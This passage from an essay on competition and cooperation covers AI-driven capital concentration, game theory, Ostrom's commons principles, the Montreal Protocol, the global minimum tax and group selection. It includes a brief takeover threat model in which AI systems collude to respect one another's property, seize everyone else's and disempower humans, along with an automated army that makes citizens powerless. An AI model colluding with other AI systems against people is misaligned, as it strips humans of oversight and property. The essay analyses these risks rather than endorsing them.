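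A standard economic model shows why this matters. Let K be the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one replaces the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use σ% more capital per worker. Then, for some constant c,

capital income / labour income = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose that capital now earns 40% of all income and that capital per worker grows tenfold. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 0.5, capital's share falls to about 6%. If σ is 2, the share rises to 68%, and it reaches 95% if capital per worker grows a thousandfold. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that, at least in the United States, capital has not been an easy substitute for labour. They expect advanced AI to make substitution easier.

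Workers don't necessarily become poor when their share of income falls. In the example with σ at 2 and a thousandfold increase in capital, workers' share drops from 60% to below 5%, but each worker earns about 13 times as much. This resembles the milder outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The worse outcome requires machines that can do everything a worker can, because then nobody would pay a worker more than the machine costs.

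When nearly all income comes from capital, the distribution of wealth determines the distribution of income, and wealth is much more unequal than income is today. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% own no shares. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer 50% of Americans, and would contribute little to an economy of robot factories.

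The gap would then keep widening, because nothing would push returns down as the rich accumulated more. Trammell and Patel conclude that those who started richest, saved the most and invested for the long run would eventually own almost everything. They recommend a global tax on capital with higher rates for the rich.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share would fall all the way to zero. That would require machines either to be perfect substitutes for people in every task or to remain profitable enough to keep accumulating forever. Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because machines become obsolete sooner. If investors want a 5% annual return and a $100,000 robot loses a tenth of its value each year, it must earn $15,000 in the first year. If next year's model halves the robot's value, it must earn $55,000.

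Albrecht thinks capital's share of income might instead settle at 60 or 70%, in which case a tax on capital would hurt workers by leaving them with less equipment and lower pay. This is a strong reply to the claim that labor's share falls to zero. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that workers lose a lot of bargaining power, and they probably would if their share of income fell from 60% to 30%.

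In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but finds the premises absurd. If AI systems are better than people at everything, they are also better at investing, so if they could own property, they would end up with most of it. He asks why we should expect people to keep their capital, or even to stay alive. He is less worried about inequality itself. In an economy that rich, a very small tax could keep everyone in luxury, and he would happily let somebody else own a galaxy if he and his family never aged or died. He worries about whether people with no jobs and little capital could make anyone pay it.

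### Votes and legal claims

Voters might choose redistribution. Trammell and Patel argue that as long as democracy lasts, full automation makes redistribution easier in one respect, because governments would not have to worry about discouraging hard work. Collecting the money would be harder because owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. The second country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years at 5% interest, but after less than one year at 100%.

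Whether democracy would last is a separate question. Trammell and Patel discuss the view that workers won the vote because industry needed them, and would lose it once industry no longer did. The evidence from oil states is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and reported in 2011 that oil did not promote dictatorship. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil harmed democracy only after about 1980, once governments had taken control of it from foreign companies. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has stayed one.

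Pensioners are a more encouraging case. Few employers need them, yet rich countries spend around 8% of national income on public pensions, partly because pensioners vote. But the police officers, soldiers and officials who make a government respect an election have parents and votes themselves. An automated army would have neither, and every oil state so far has still needed human soldiers.

Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might also keep power because they may be able to threaten great damage, even if the economy does not need them. They compare keeping power to exercise, which people once got from their work and now have to arrange for themselves. They admit that nobody should want this power to be great enough to bring down the world. The threat also seems a poor foundation for democracy, since a government with very capable AI would have every reason to disarm its citizens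 first.

The remaining reply is that the law would protect people's property. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law against superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. He also quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd to imagine machines with fantastic abilities that still obey the property laws of 2025. Others have proposed letting AI systems own property to give them a stake in the legal system. Mowshowitz answers that the AI systems could agree to respect one another's property and take everyone else's.

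Owners who could not defend their property by force have lost it before. England's monasteries had held their land for centuries with good legal title, but Henry VIII closed them between 1536 and 1541 and took the land, and Parliament passed the laws he needed to do it.

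## Coordination through agreement and enforcement

Coordination, the fourth of Alexander's brakes, combines agreement with enforcement. A legal title, for example, protects its owner only if somebody will enforce it. Governments supply both agreement and enforcement, but so do many other groups. A school forbids cheating and punishes pupils who cheat, and the pupils themselves may shun a cheat. Criminal gangs can coordinate their members too, since two prisoners will both stay silent if a mob boss threatens to shoot whoever confesses.

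Alexander warns that enforcers can fall into traps too. A government that keeps its own companies out of one may be stuck in another with foreign governments. He makes an exception for absolute monarchs, but several readers objected that real monarchs also have rivals. In *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that every ruler depends on supporters who could replace him. A dictator has fewer supporters to satisfy, so he can buy their loyalty with private favours at everyone else's expense. Steve, the farmer who made himself King of the Lake, would need henchmen and have to keep them happy.

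### Cooperation without a king

In any one month, a fish farmer gains $299 by switching off the filter, whatever the others do. But the farmers will still be neighbours next month, so they can make their future behaviour depend on what happens now. Each farmer could filter as long as everybody has always filtered, and stop for good after a single defection, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger.

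Whether it works depends on three payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma (temptation T, reward R and punishment P) and on δ (delta), the weight a player gives to next month's earnings relative to this month's. If a dollar next month is worth 90 cents now, δ is 0.9. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the game will end.

Cooperating forever is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

Defecting now brings T once and P in every later month, which is worth

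T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

On the lake, T is 999, R is 700 and P is 0, so δ must be at least 299/999, or about 0.30. Hardly any real farmer is impatient enough to fall below that. At an interest rate of 1% a month, δ is about 0.99. The punishment doesn't have to last forever, because a single month of universal pollution would deter anyone whose δ is at least 299/700, or about 0.43. The threat is also believable, because nobody has to make a sacrifice to punish the cheat. Once the others have stopped filtering, a farmer who carries on alone only loses money.

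The argument fails if everyone knows which month will be the last. Nobody has a reason to filter in that month, so nobody has any future cooperation to protect by filtering in the month before, and so on back to the start. People often don't follow this logic. The two colleagues who played the first prisoner's dilemma in 1950 knew it would last a hundred rounds, and they both cooperated in sixty of them.

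### Unnoticed cheating and bad agreements

A grim trigger also requires the others to notice a defection. If they take a year, the cheat earns $999 a month for twelve months, and the condition becomes δ¹² ≥ 0.30, which requires a δ of at least 0.90. If they never notice, no amount of patience is enough. One farm's waste lowers each neighbour's earnings only from $700 to $699, a drop easily mistaken for normal monthly variation.

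The opposite mistake, treating an accident as cheating, is just as dangerous. Suppose each filter breaks down by accident in one month out of 10,000. With a thousand farms, there is a 9.5% chance every month that at least one filter fails, so if the neighbours mistake these failures for cheating, the clean lake would last less than a year on average. Cooperation survives such accidents better when punishments are milder, but milder punishments deter cheating less.

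Even with perfect information, cooperation is only one of the possible outcomes. If everybody expects everybody else to pollute forever, polluting is each farmer's best choice. By the folk theorem, almost any pattern in which each player gets more than the punishment payoff can last if the players are patient enough. For example, 600 farms might filter and earn $300 each while the other 400 never filter and earn $600 each. If the 600 expect any further defection to ruin the lake, they will keep filtering as long as δ is at least 0.50. The country where everyone gives themselves electric shocks works the same way, because its citizens punish anyone who fails to punish.

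### An optimist's reply to the essay

In 2015 a blogger answered Alexander's essay almost paragraph by paragraph, arguing that most real dilemmas are repeated and that intelligent players usually learn to cooperate in them. The blogger also accuses Alexander of assuming that people are 100% selfish, when the outcome would be different if they were only 95% selfish. In the shock country, for example, someone could tell their family over dinner that the rules are absurd. Their relatives would not kill them for saying so, and the idea could spread between circles of friends until nobody enforced the rules.

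Some experimental evidence supports this view of people. The blogger cites a 2013 study in which Menusch Khadjavi and Andreas Lange had inmates of a German women's prison play a prisoner's dilemma once. More than half of the inmates cooperated, compared with 37% of students.

Farmers who are 95% selfish would not run their filters voluntarily, if that means they value a stranger's dollar at five cents. A filter saves 999 other farms a dollar each, which is worth about $50 to such a farmer, but it costs its owner $299 more than it earns. Kindness alone would be enough only if farmers valued a stranger's dollar at about 30 cents. A little kindness has more effect when it motivates people to enforce the rules. A farmer who values a stranger's dollar at five cents would go to about $35 worth of trouble to report a neighbour whose filter was off, if the report got it switched on again.

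The blogger's solution for the lake is a contract that fines anyone who doesn't filter and takes effect only if all thousand farmers sign. This is clever, because Mike, who earned $999 by staying out of the earlier pact, would now earn nothing by refusing. However, any farmer could threaten not to sign unless the others paid, and the blogger leaves such disputes to the courts. A contract enforced by a court is also what Alexander means by coordination. The blogger makes a good case that coordination is a stronger brake today than Alexander suggests, but says much less about the future, because the reply treats software minds and superintelligence as separate problems and doesn't try to solve them.

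### Large groups and shared resources

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a large group may fail to act even when every member would benefit. Each member bears the full cost of contributing but gets only a small share of the benefit. On the lake, a filter costs $300 and saves its owner only $1. If three companies owned 333 farms each, every filter would save its owner $333, so all three would install filters without any agreement. Olson concluded that large groups need either compulsion or some private reward for those who contribute. Doctors, for instance, joined the American Medical Association partly for its journal and its help with malpractice suits.

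Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, collected cases in which people had managed without either a ruler or private ownership. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared such successes with failures and found that lasting arrangements tended to share eight features:

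1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's duties are in proportion to their benefits.
3. Most users can take part in changing the rules.
4. The people who monitor the rules are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and rise for repeated or serious offences.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
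7. The government lets them organize.
8. Large systems are built up from smaller groups.

Ostrom's fourth and fifth design principles, monitoring and graduated sanctions, address the weaknesses of the grim trigger. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers draw lots each September for named spots along the coast, and every day each boat moves one spot along. Anyone who takes the wrong spot will meet the person whose turn it is, so monitoring requires no extra work. Graduated sanctions start with small penalties, so an accident or a moment of temptation doesn't destroy the arrangement.

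Later evidence mostly supports Ostrom. Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found that most fitted the eight principles. In a 2005 study of 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries, Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom found that forests were in better condition where users regularly monitored the rules, though users may also monitor more when a forest is still worth protecting. In a laboratory experiment that Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner reported in 1992, players who shared a resource earned about a fifth of the possible gains when they couldn't talk, and about nine-tenths when they could talk and chose their own system of fines. When players could fine each other but couldn't talk, they fined so much that they ended up worse off than with no fines.

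Olson and Ostrom disagree less than it first appears. The successful groups Ostrom studied used the compulsion Olson thought necessary, but imposed it on themselves. The groups in her main cases ranged from about 50 to 15,000 people, who mostly lived near each other and expected their children to stay. A lake with a thousand farms is within that range, but in a market with millions of strangers, Olson's pessimism seems justified unless a state steps in.

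### The Montreal Protocol

The world's roughly two hundred states are a small group by Ostrom's standards, but no court can compel them all. Their best-known success is the phase-out of CFCs, gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1987 some two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments required rich countries to stop making almost all CFCs by 1996 and other countries to do so by 2010. Every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty by 2009, and use of the chemicals it covers has fallen by about 99%. Its scientific panel expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

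One reason for this success is that the United States, the largest player, had little to gain by cheating. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that cutting CFCs would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country joined in. This put the United States in the same position as a company that owns more than 300 farms on the lake.

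The treaty changed the incentives for other countries, which had less at stake. Members agreed not to trade CFCs, or many of the products that contained them, with countries outside the treaty. The economist Scott Barrett argues that this clause was decisive, because once most countries had joined, any country that stayed out lost its markets. Members had little to lose by carrying out the threat, since shutting out foreign goods protected their own manufacturers. From 1991 a fund also paid the extra costs of poorer countries, and China and India joined soon afterwards. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no such trade penalty. When Canada announced in 2011 that it was leaving, its emissions were far above its target, but it paid no penalty.

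Scientists also detected violations of the ozone treaty. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had risen by about 25% since 2012, although official production was close to zero. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again without a trade ban.

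### How far corporate taxes have fallen

Alexander's tenth example, in which governments cut taxes to lure companies from one another, is harder to stop because some governments profit from this competition. The average official tax rate on company profits fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.5% in 2019, according to *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026) from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The rate was 21.2% in 2020 and is still 21.2% in 2026. If it had kept falling at the earlier pace, it would now be about 19%.

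Governments have not lost revenue from company taxes, even though rates have fallen. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* reports that, on average across countries, these taxes supplied 12.3% of all tax revenue in 2000 and 17.3% in 2023. The OECD's *Corporate tax revenues remain elevated while tax rates stabilise* (2026) reports that in low-income countries they rose from 0.8% of GDP to 3.1%. Lower rates can bring in more money if profits grow or governments close loopholes, so the fall in official rates overstates how much revenue governments have given up.

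Nobody is sure why corporate tax rates stopped falling. According to RegFollower, a tax news site, the OECD suggested in 2024 that governments may have been anticipating a global minimum tax. *Global corporate tax rates stabilize after decades of decline*, in Accounting Today, reports another OECD suggestion, that countries needed money after their pandemic spending. The average rate levelled off in 2020, a year before governments agreed on the minimum tax and four years before any of them collected it, so the agreement can hardly be the whole explanation.

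Large countries also have less reason than small ones to compete by cutting corporate taxes. If a country whose companies earn €100 billion in profits cuts its rate from 20% to 10%, it loses €10 billion in revenue unless it attracts another €100 billion of profits from abroad. An island with €1 billion of local profits needs to attract only another €1 billion to break even. This helps explain why places such as Bermuda set a rate of zero while Germany and Japan did not.

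The blogger who answered Alexander wrote that if races between jurisdictions were common, the whole world would look like Hong Kong. Hong Kong's standard corporate tax rate is 16.5%, and the world has moved more than halfway to that rate since 2000. The evidence on other races is mixed. David Wheeler reported in 2001 that air pollution had fallen in the cities of China, Brazil and Mexico while foreign investment poured in, but William Olney found in 2013 that countries do weaken job protection to compete for investment. Pollution rules may have held up better because voters have to breathe the air that a lax government allows.

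### The global minimum tax

More than 135 countries agreed in 2021 that multinationals with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* describes a top-up tax that makes up the difference where a company pays less. If a group makes a profit of €100 million on an island that taxes it at 5%, it owes another €10 million, less an allowance for staff and physical assets. The island may collect the top-up first. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

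A tax haven that keeps its 5% rate therefore does little for the company and leaves €10 million to a foreign treasury. Like the trade clause in the Montreal Protocol, this makes joining attractive once enough others have joined, and nobody has to make a sacrifice to enforce it.

The United States withdrew from the global minimum tax deal in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied the top-up tax to American companies. 147 countries and territories then accepted a compromise, presented in the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025). Under the terms set out in *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*, groups with an American parent no longer owe top-ups to foreign countries on profits they earn elsewhere, for financial years starting in 2026 or later. They still owe top-ups to any country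 that charges them on profits earned in its own territory. Other countries can apply for the same exemption if their own taxes are high enough, but early in 2026 only the United States had it. Members will review the effects by 2029.

This weakens the part of the scheme that made it self-enforcing. If an island without its own top-up tax lets an American group pay 5% tax, other members of the agreement can no longer collect the difference between that and the minimum rate. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, which limits the company's saving, but the island has less reason to sign up than before.

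So far, tax havens have stayed in the Pillar 2 agreement on a minimum corporate tax. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) collects reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls, and that fewer than 10% of multinationals in Guernsey are leaving because of the higher tax. Ireland, long a favourite of American technology companies, expects €5 billion from the top-up tax next year, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

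*MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* compares multinationals just above the €750 million threshold with those just below it, before and after the tax began in 2024. Its main result, according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026), is that the share of profits the larger groups paid in tax rose by 1 to 2 percentage points. The OECD (2026) reports no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment.

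Michel (2026), in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, replies that one year is too short to tell, and that other research implies investment will eventually fall by about 8%. He points out that only about 55 countries have begun to apply the tax and it raised €79 to 109 billion in 2024, around a third of what the OECD had forecast. He also thinks the agreement was probably unnecessary, because countries could tax their own multinationals' foreign profits, as the United States already did. That is a fair point about large countries, but it doesn't explain why Guernsey raised its taxes, which it did only when other countries were about to collect the money instead.

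Governments can also keep competing through tax credits. Under the 2026 rules, a country may give a company credits for research, jobs or production without triggering a top-up tax, within a limit that is usually 5.5% of the company's payroll or of the depreciation on its physical assets there, whichever is higher. A company with a payroll of €200 million could receive at least €11 million a year. To qualify, a company needs real staff or factories in the country, and not just a registered address. But the credits make the agreement harder to police than the ban on CFCs, because a government can hand back part of a company's tax and call it support for research, while scientists can detect illegal CFC emissions from hundreds of kilometres away.

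## Cooperative norms as a competitive advantage

Governments negotiated the ban on CFCs and the minimum tax, but cooperation can also spread without a plan, because people who work well together often beat people who don't. Charles Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that a tribe whose members were always ready to help one another, and to sacrifice themselves for the common good, would defeat most other tribes. If this is how people became loyal, fair and angry at cheats, competition created some of the values that Alexander expects it to destroy.

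Darwin also saw the difficulty that the bravest men would die in greater numbers than the rest, and so leave fewer children to inherit their courage. Selfishness helps members compete within a tribe but weakens the tribe against other tribes, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

### Selection within groups and between them

Suppose two islands have 100 rats each, and some rats stand guard against hawks. Guards protect everyone on their island but have less time to eat. A rat on an island without guards leaves 10 young. Guards raise that number for every rat on their island, by 5 if all the rats stand guard, but each guard leaves one fewer than the rats there that don't guard. The first island starts with 80 guards and the second with 20.

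| | Young per guard | Young per other rat | Guards' share before | Guards' share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First island | 13 | 14 | 80% | 78.8% |
| Second island | 10 | 11 | 20% | 18.5% |
| Both together | 12.4 | 11.6 | 50% | 51.7% |

Guards lose ground on each island but gain overall, because the island with more guards raises more young.

This works only if the groups differ enough. Biologists measure the difference with F_ST, the share of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups. It is 0 if every group has the same mix and 1 if everyone within a group is alike but the groups differ. On the two islands it is 0.36. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, give the condition for a cooperative trait to spread:

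group benefit / individual cost > (1 − F_ST) / F_ST

The group benefit is how much better the average member does in a group where everyone cooperates than in one where nobody does. The individual cost is how much worse a cooperator does than a selfish neighbour in the same group. Selection within groups can act only on the variation inside them, so the formula weights the cost by 1 − F_ST and the benefit by F_ST.

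An island where every rat stands guard raises 14 young per rat instead of 10, a benefit of 4. Guarding has a cost of 1, so the ratio of benefit to cost is 4, which exceeds the required 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8. If the islands had started with 55 and 45 guards, F_ST would have been 0.01 and the ratio would have had to exceed 99.

The condition describes a single generation. Guards are still declining on both islands and will eventually disappear from both unless something renews the difference between the islands. Cooperation of this kind lasts only if groups keep splitting, dying out or starting afresh, or if something else keeps them different.

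### Cells, beetles and hens

Alexander's *Studies On Slack* applies this argument to cancer. A cell that divides as fast as it can will outnumber its neighbours, and thirty doublings produce a billion cells, enough for a tumour of about a gram. But the tumour may kill the body, so selection among bodies has favoured defences. Damaged cells destroy themselves, the immune system kills others, and most cell lines can divide only a limited number of times. The cells also have little to compete for, because nearly all of them share the same genes.

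These defences are far from perfect, since about 40% of Americans are diagnosed with cancer at some point. But larger animals seem to have better ones. In 2015, Lisa Abegglen and colleagues reported that humans have one copy of a gene that makes damaged cells destroy themselves, while elephants have about twenty, though most of those are incomplete. They estimated that cancer kills about 5% of elephants, compared with 11 to 25% of people, even though an elephant has many more cells that could become cancerous.

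Alexander argues that the body succeeds because its cells follow shared rules that can evolve. Foxes, which have no such rules, breed until they run out of rabbits and then starve, although they would all do better if they bred more slowly.

He also describes an experiment in which scientists killed off insect populations that grew too large, hoping the insects would evolve to have fewer young. Instead, he says, the insects started eating one another's young. He doesn't name the study, but it sounds like the work on flour beetles that the biologist Michael Wade published in 1976 and 1977.

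Wade started 48 populations of 16 adult beetles in each treatment and counted the adults after 37 days. He founded the next set from the smallest populations in one treatment and from the largest in another. In a control treatment, each population founded its own successor. The control populations shrank from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds, which Wade attributed to selection among individual beetles. The selected populations diverged from the controls within three or four rounds, at times by more than 200%. The widest gaps must have been in the populations selected for large size, because a population can't be more than 100% smaller than another.

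Alexander's account is therefore only partly right. Wade found changes in cannibalism, but also in how many eggs the beetles laid and how fast they developed. The experiment also worked, because selection between groups changed their size in the direction he chose. Alexander leaves out the populations selected for large size, which are a better test because group selection had to overcome the decline that individual selection caused in the controls. But he is still right to warn that selection between groups favors a result, and that the members may produce it in an ugly way.

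A breeder who picks the hens that lay the most eggs may be picking bullies, which lay well because they injure their cage mates. From 1982, the poultry geneticist William Muir housed each family of sisters and half-sisters in its own cage and kept or rejected whole cages. In 1996 he reported that annual mortality had fallen from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the third. Eggs per hen rose from 91 a year to 237.

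The hens in each cage were related, which made selection between cages more effective. Among half-sisters, roughly a quarter of the genetic variation lies between families, so a trait's benefit to the cage has to be only about three times its harm to the hen for the trait to spread. Muir and Wade also chose which groups would breed, so their experiments show that selection between groups can be powerful, but not that it often is in nature.

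### How culture keeps groups different

In nature, migration usually makes groups too genetically similar for competition between them to favor cooperation. Sewall Wright showed that if each group receives M migrants per generation, F_ST, the share of genetic variation that lies between groups, settles at about 1/(1 + 4M), whatever the size of the groups. One migrant per generation gives an F_ST of 0.2. Ten give only 0.024, and cooperation can then spread only if its benefit is at least about 40 times its cost.

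Differences in norms between groups can survive much more migration than genetic differences can, because a migrant can adopt new norms but not new genes. Richerson and colleagues describe several reasons why groups stay different. People tend to copy whatever most of their neighbours do, and groups punish those who don't. People also imitate local leaders, and they use dialect and dress to decide whom to learn from. Outsiders find it hard to copy a whole institution because they seldom see all its rules at work. In a simulation in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, groups came to differ greatly in behaviour while their genes stayed much the same.

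Handley and Mathew (*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, 2020) measured these differences among four herding peoples in northern Kenya: the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. They asked 759 people whether they agreed with 49 norms. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) compared neighbouring countries, using the World Values Survey for culture and published data for genes. The last column of the table applies the condition above.

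| Groups compared | F_ST | Benefit needed for each unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Genes, 27 adjacent ethnic groups in Congo (largest value) | 0.002 | 499 |
| Genes, neighbouring countries | about 0.005 | about 200 |
| Norms, Kenyan clans and territorial sections | 0.002–0.058 | 499–16 |
| Norms, neighbouring countries | about 0.08 | about 12 |
| Norms, Kenyan ethnic groups | 0.087–0.215 | 10–4 |

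These figures are only a rough guide. People in two countries may answer a survey differently because their incomes or laws differ, not because they inherited different norms. Even a ratio of four is demanding for pure self-sacrifice, which *Why cultural distance can promote* calls an extreme test.

Punishment makes the test much easier to pass. If angry neighbours take as much food from rats who refuse to stand guard as guards lose by standing guard, then guards are no worse off than idlers, and any benefit to the group is enough. Groups of patient players may settle into very different norms, good or bad, according to the folk theorem. Competition can then spread the norms of the groups that do best, without anyone acting against their own interest.

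Cooperative norms can also spread without bloodshed, when a successful group attracts migrants or imitators rather than replacing its rivals. Richerson and colleagues give the example of German dye makers, who built the first industrial research laboratories in the 19th century and dominated the world market by 1900. British and American firms later copied their methods on a large scale.

### Clans, herders and firms

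The idea also requires groups to fail often enough. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Richerson tested this in 1995 with records from New Guinea, where clans fought constantly. According to Peter Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle*, they found that between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans died out in each 25-year generation, depending on the ethnic group, with a median of 16.7%. At the median rate, half of all clans would disappear in about 95 years. Most members of the clans that died out survived by joining relatives in other clans. Soltis and his colleagues calculated that at such rates a helpful norm would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups.

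That is slow, and Turchin thinks even this overstates the effect. Clans that fight each other usually share a language and culture, so few norms change when one replaces another. New Guinea has more than a thousand languages, which suggests whole cultures there rarely die out. On the Eurasian steppe, by contrast, a few peoples replaced many others across thousands of kilometres. Turchin, who believes war between cultures built large states, concludes that New Guinea's wars did almost nothing to promote large-scale cooperation.

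Handley and Mathew tested a different prediction, that people should feel more obliged to help strangers from similar cultures if competition between cultures shaped the norms of cooperation. They described 16 situations, such as sharing a well or stealing a stranger's livestock, and varied the group the stranger belonged to. As F_ST between the participant's group and the stranger's rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that the participant would favour cooperation fell by nearly half. Differences in norms about raiding predicted cooperation best.

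Geographic distance had no clear effect on cooperation once the analysis accounted for culture. But distance and cultural difference had a correlation of 0.93, so their effects are difficult to separate. The Rendille were also more willing to cooperate with the Samburu than with other Rendille clans, although the other clans are culturally closer to them. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on the Samburu's friendship. The study fits the theory, but it doesn't show that any group grew or disappeared because of its norms.

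In a 2018 article, Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele found that people trusted others more if their firms faced more competition, if they moved to a more competitive industry or if competition increased in their US state. Trust also rose in a laboratory when the researchers put people into groups that faced more competition. This is the opposite of a race to the bottom, and it makes sense because firms that compete with each other need their own staff to cooperate.

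A laboratory game showed a similar effect. *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Eckel, Fatas and colleagues, 2016) let players contribute to a fund that benefited their whole group, and eliminated the groups that earned least. Contributions became very high. But the players presumably wanted to stay in the game, so contributing was also in their own interest. The workers in the 2018 study may likewise have adapted to their new circumstances long before any untrusting firm went bankrupt. Both studies support the objection to Alexander by showing that competition between groups can make people cooperate, but neither shows that selection gradually changed their values.

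### Pinker's objections

Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, thinks group selection makes less sense the more carefully one examines it. He complains that people use the term for many different things, most of which are not alternatives to selection on genes. An empire that conquers its neighbours grows larger, but it does not produce many small copies of itself the way an animal does. People also design their institutions, whereas mutations are random. And many people who appear to sacrifice themselves for a group hope for a reward or are forced to obey, as in armies, which have long shot deserters.

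Henrich, the anthropologist who ran the ultimatum games, answers that models of cultural evolution start with how people learn, then calculate what happens to a population of such learners. They don't assume that anything copies itself exactly. Richerson and colleagues also accept that much cooperation depends on rewards and punishments. If an army wins because it shoots deserters, other armies may copy the practice, so the theory can apply even if no soldier is selfless.

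Multilevel selection is less settled than Wilson (2017) suggests in *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*, which counts Pinker among the few respected scientists who still doubt it. Some psychologists think people are kind to strangers because human instincts evolved in small bands, where almost nobody was a stranger for long. Richerson and colleagues themselves say they cannot precisely quantify how much selection between cultures has contributed compared with other causes. Part of the dispute is also about how to describe evolutionary change, since biologists can often treat the same change as selection among groups or among genes and get the same answer.

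Pinker's point about force matters more to Alexander's argument than the dispute over terms does. Competition between groups may produce people who care about each other or rules that force selfish people to behave, and only the first outcome would preserve the feelings Alexander wants to save.

### Millidge's case for competition

In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition had produced the feelings as well as the rules. He was considering a world with perhaps trillions of AI systems and no single ruler, and he began with Alexander's essay. He said that humans evolved under harsh Malthusian competition, so if such competition always destroyed values, people would not have any.

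He explains each value by its use. Affection helps animals find allies who will support them in bad times. Play and curiosity are ways of exploring. Anger makes people punish cheats, and even envy is useful, because it stops anyone from growing so powerful that they can ignore everyone else. Justice, duty and charity are ideas that societies developed from these drives and taught to their children, because they helped large numbers of people work together. He thinks slack mostly causes these values to decay.

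There is something circular about taking comfort from this. People judge the results of human evolution by standards that evolution gave them, so it is hardly surprising that they approve. A society of ruthless machines that emerged from a different competition might be just as pleased with its own values. Millidge's argument does show that competition can produce love and fairness, but to expect it to do so again, one has to know what made it happen the first time. He names six conditions:

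1. Many agents have roughly equal power, so they can band together against a bully.
2. They can gain from working together.
3. Cheating is possible, so they need ways to prevent it.
4. They meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved.
5. They can communicate well enough to make agreements.
6. They can't calculate exactly when cheating would pay, so they rely on general rules such as "do not steal".

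### Whether AI societies would meet the conditions

AI systems can exchange information much faster than people can speak, and they need never forget a betrayal. But a reputation also requires a fixed identity, and a program that could change its name or merge with another might escape its reputation.

Equal power among agents is much less certain. Millidge points out that the strongest agent may still be weaker than all the others combined. If one system had 30% of the world's computers, the others could still stop it by acting together. If it had most of them, it would have little need for allies. AI systems could also keep each other in check while all being far stronger than people. One reader of the talk observed that humans cooperate with each other quite well, but that their treatment of other animals is not encouraging.

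How much agents gain from cooperation depends on their goals. People have many wants and can usually find something to trade. Two AIs with a single goal each, one to make paper clips and the other to make staplers, have less to offer each other, although they might still agree to divide their resources.

The other two conditions could fail if AI systems became too good at cooperating. If they could read each other's thoughts, nobody could cheat, and anger at cheats would have no purpose. Millidge thinks this might be a good thing. If they could always work out whether a theft would benefit them, they would not need a rule against stealing. They might build something recognizable as a civilization without having what a moral philosopher would call values.

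Early experiments suggest that how cooperative AI agents become depends heavily on their starting point. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of AI agents play a game in which each could give resources to another, who received more than the giver lost. The agents could see how others had recently behaved, and the more successful ones survived into the next generation and passed on their strategies. Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous over the generations than those based on GPT-4o, but the outcome also varied between runs with the same model. The models are old and the game is simple, but the results fit Millidge's other hope, that AI systems learn human values from what people have written. If they do, competition would have to preserve those values rather than create them.

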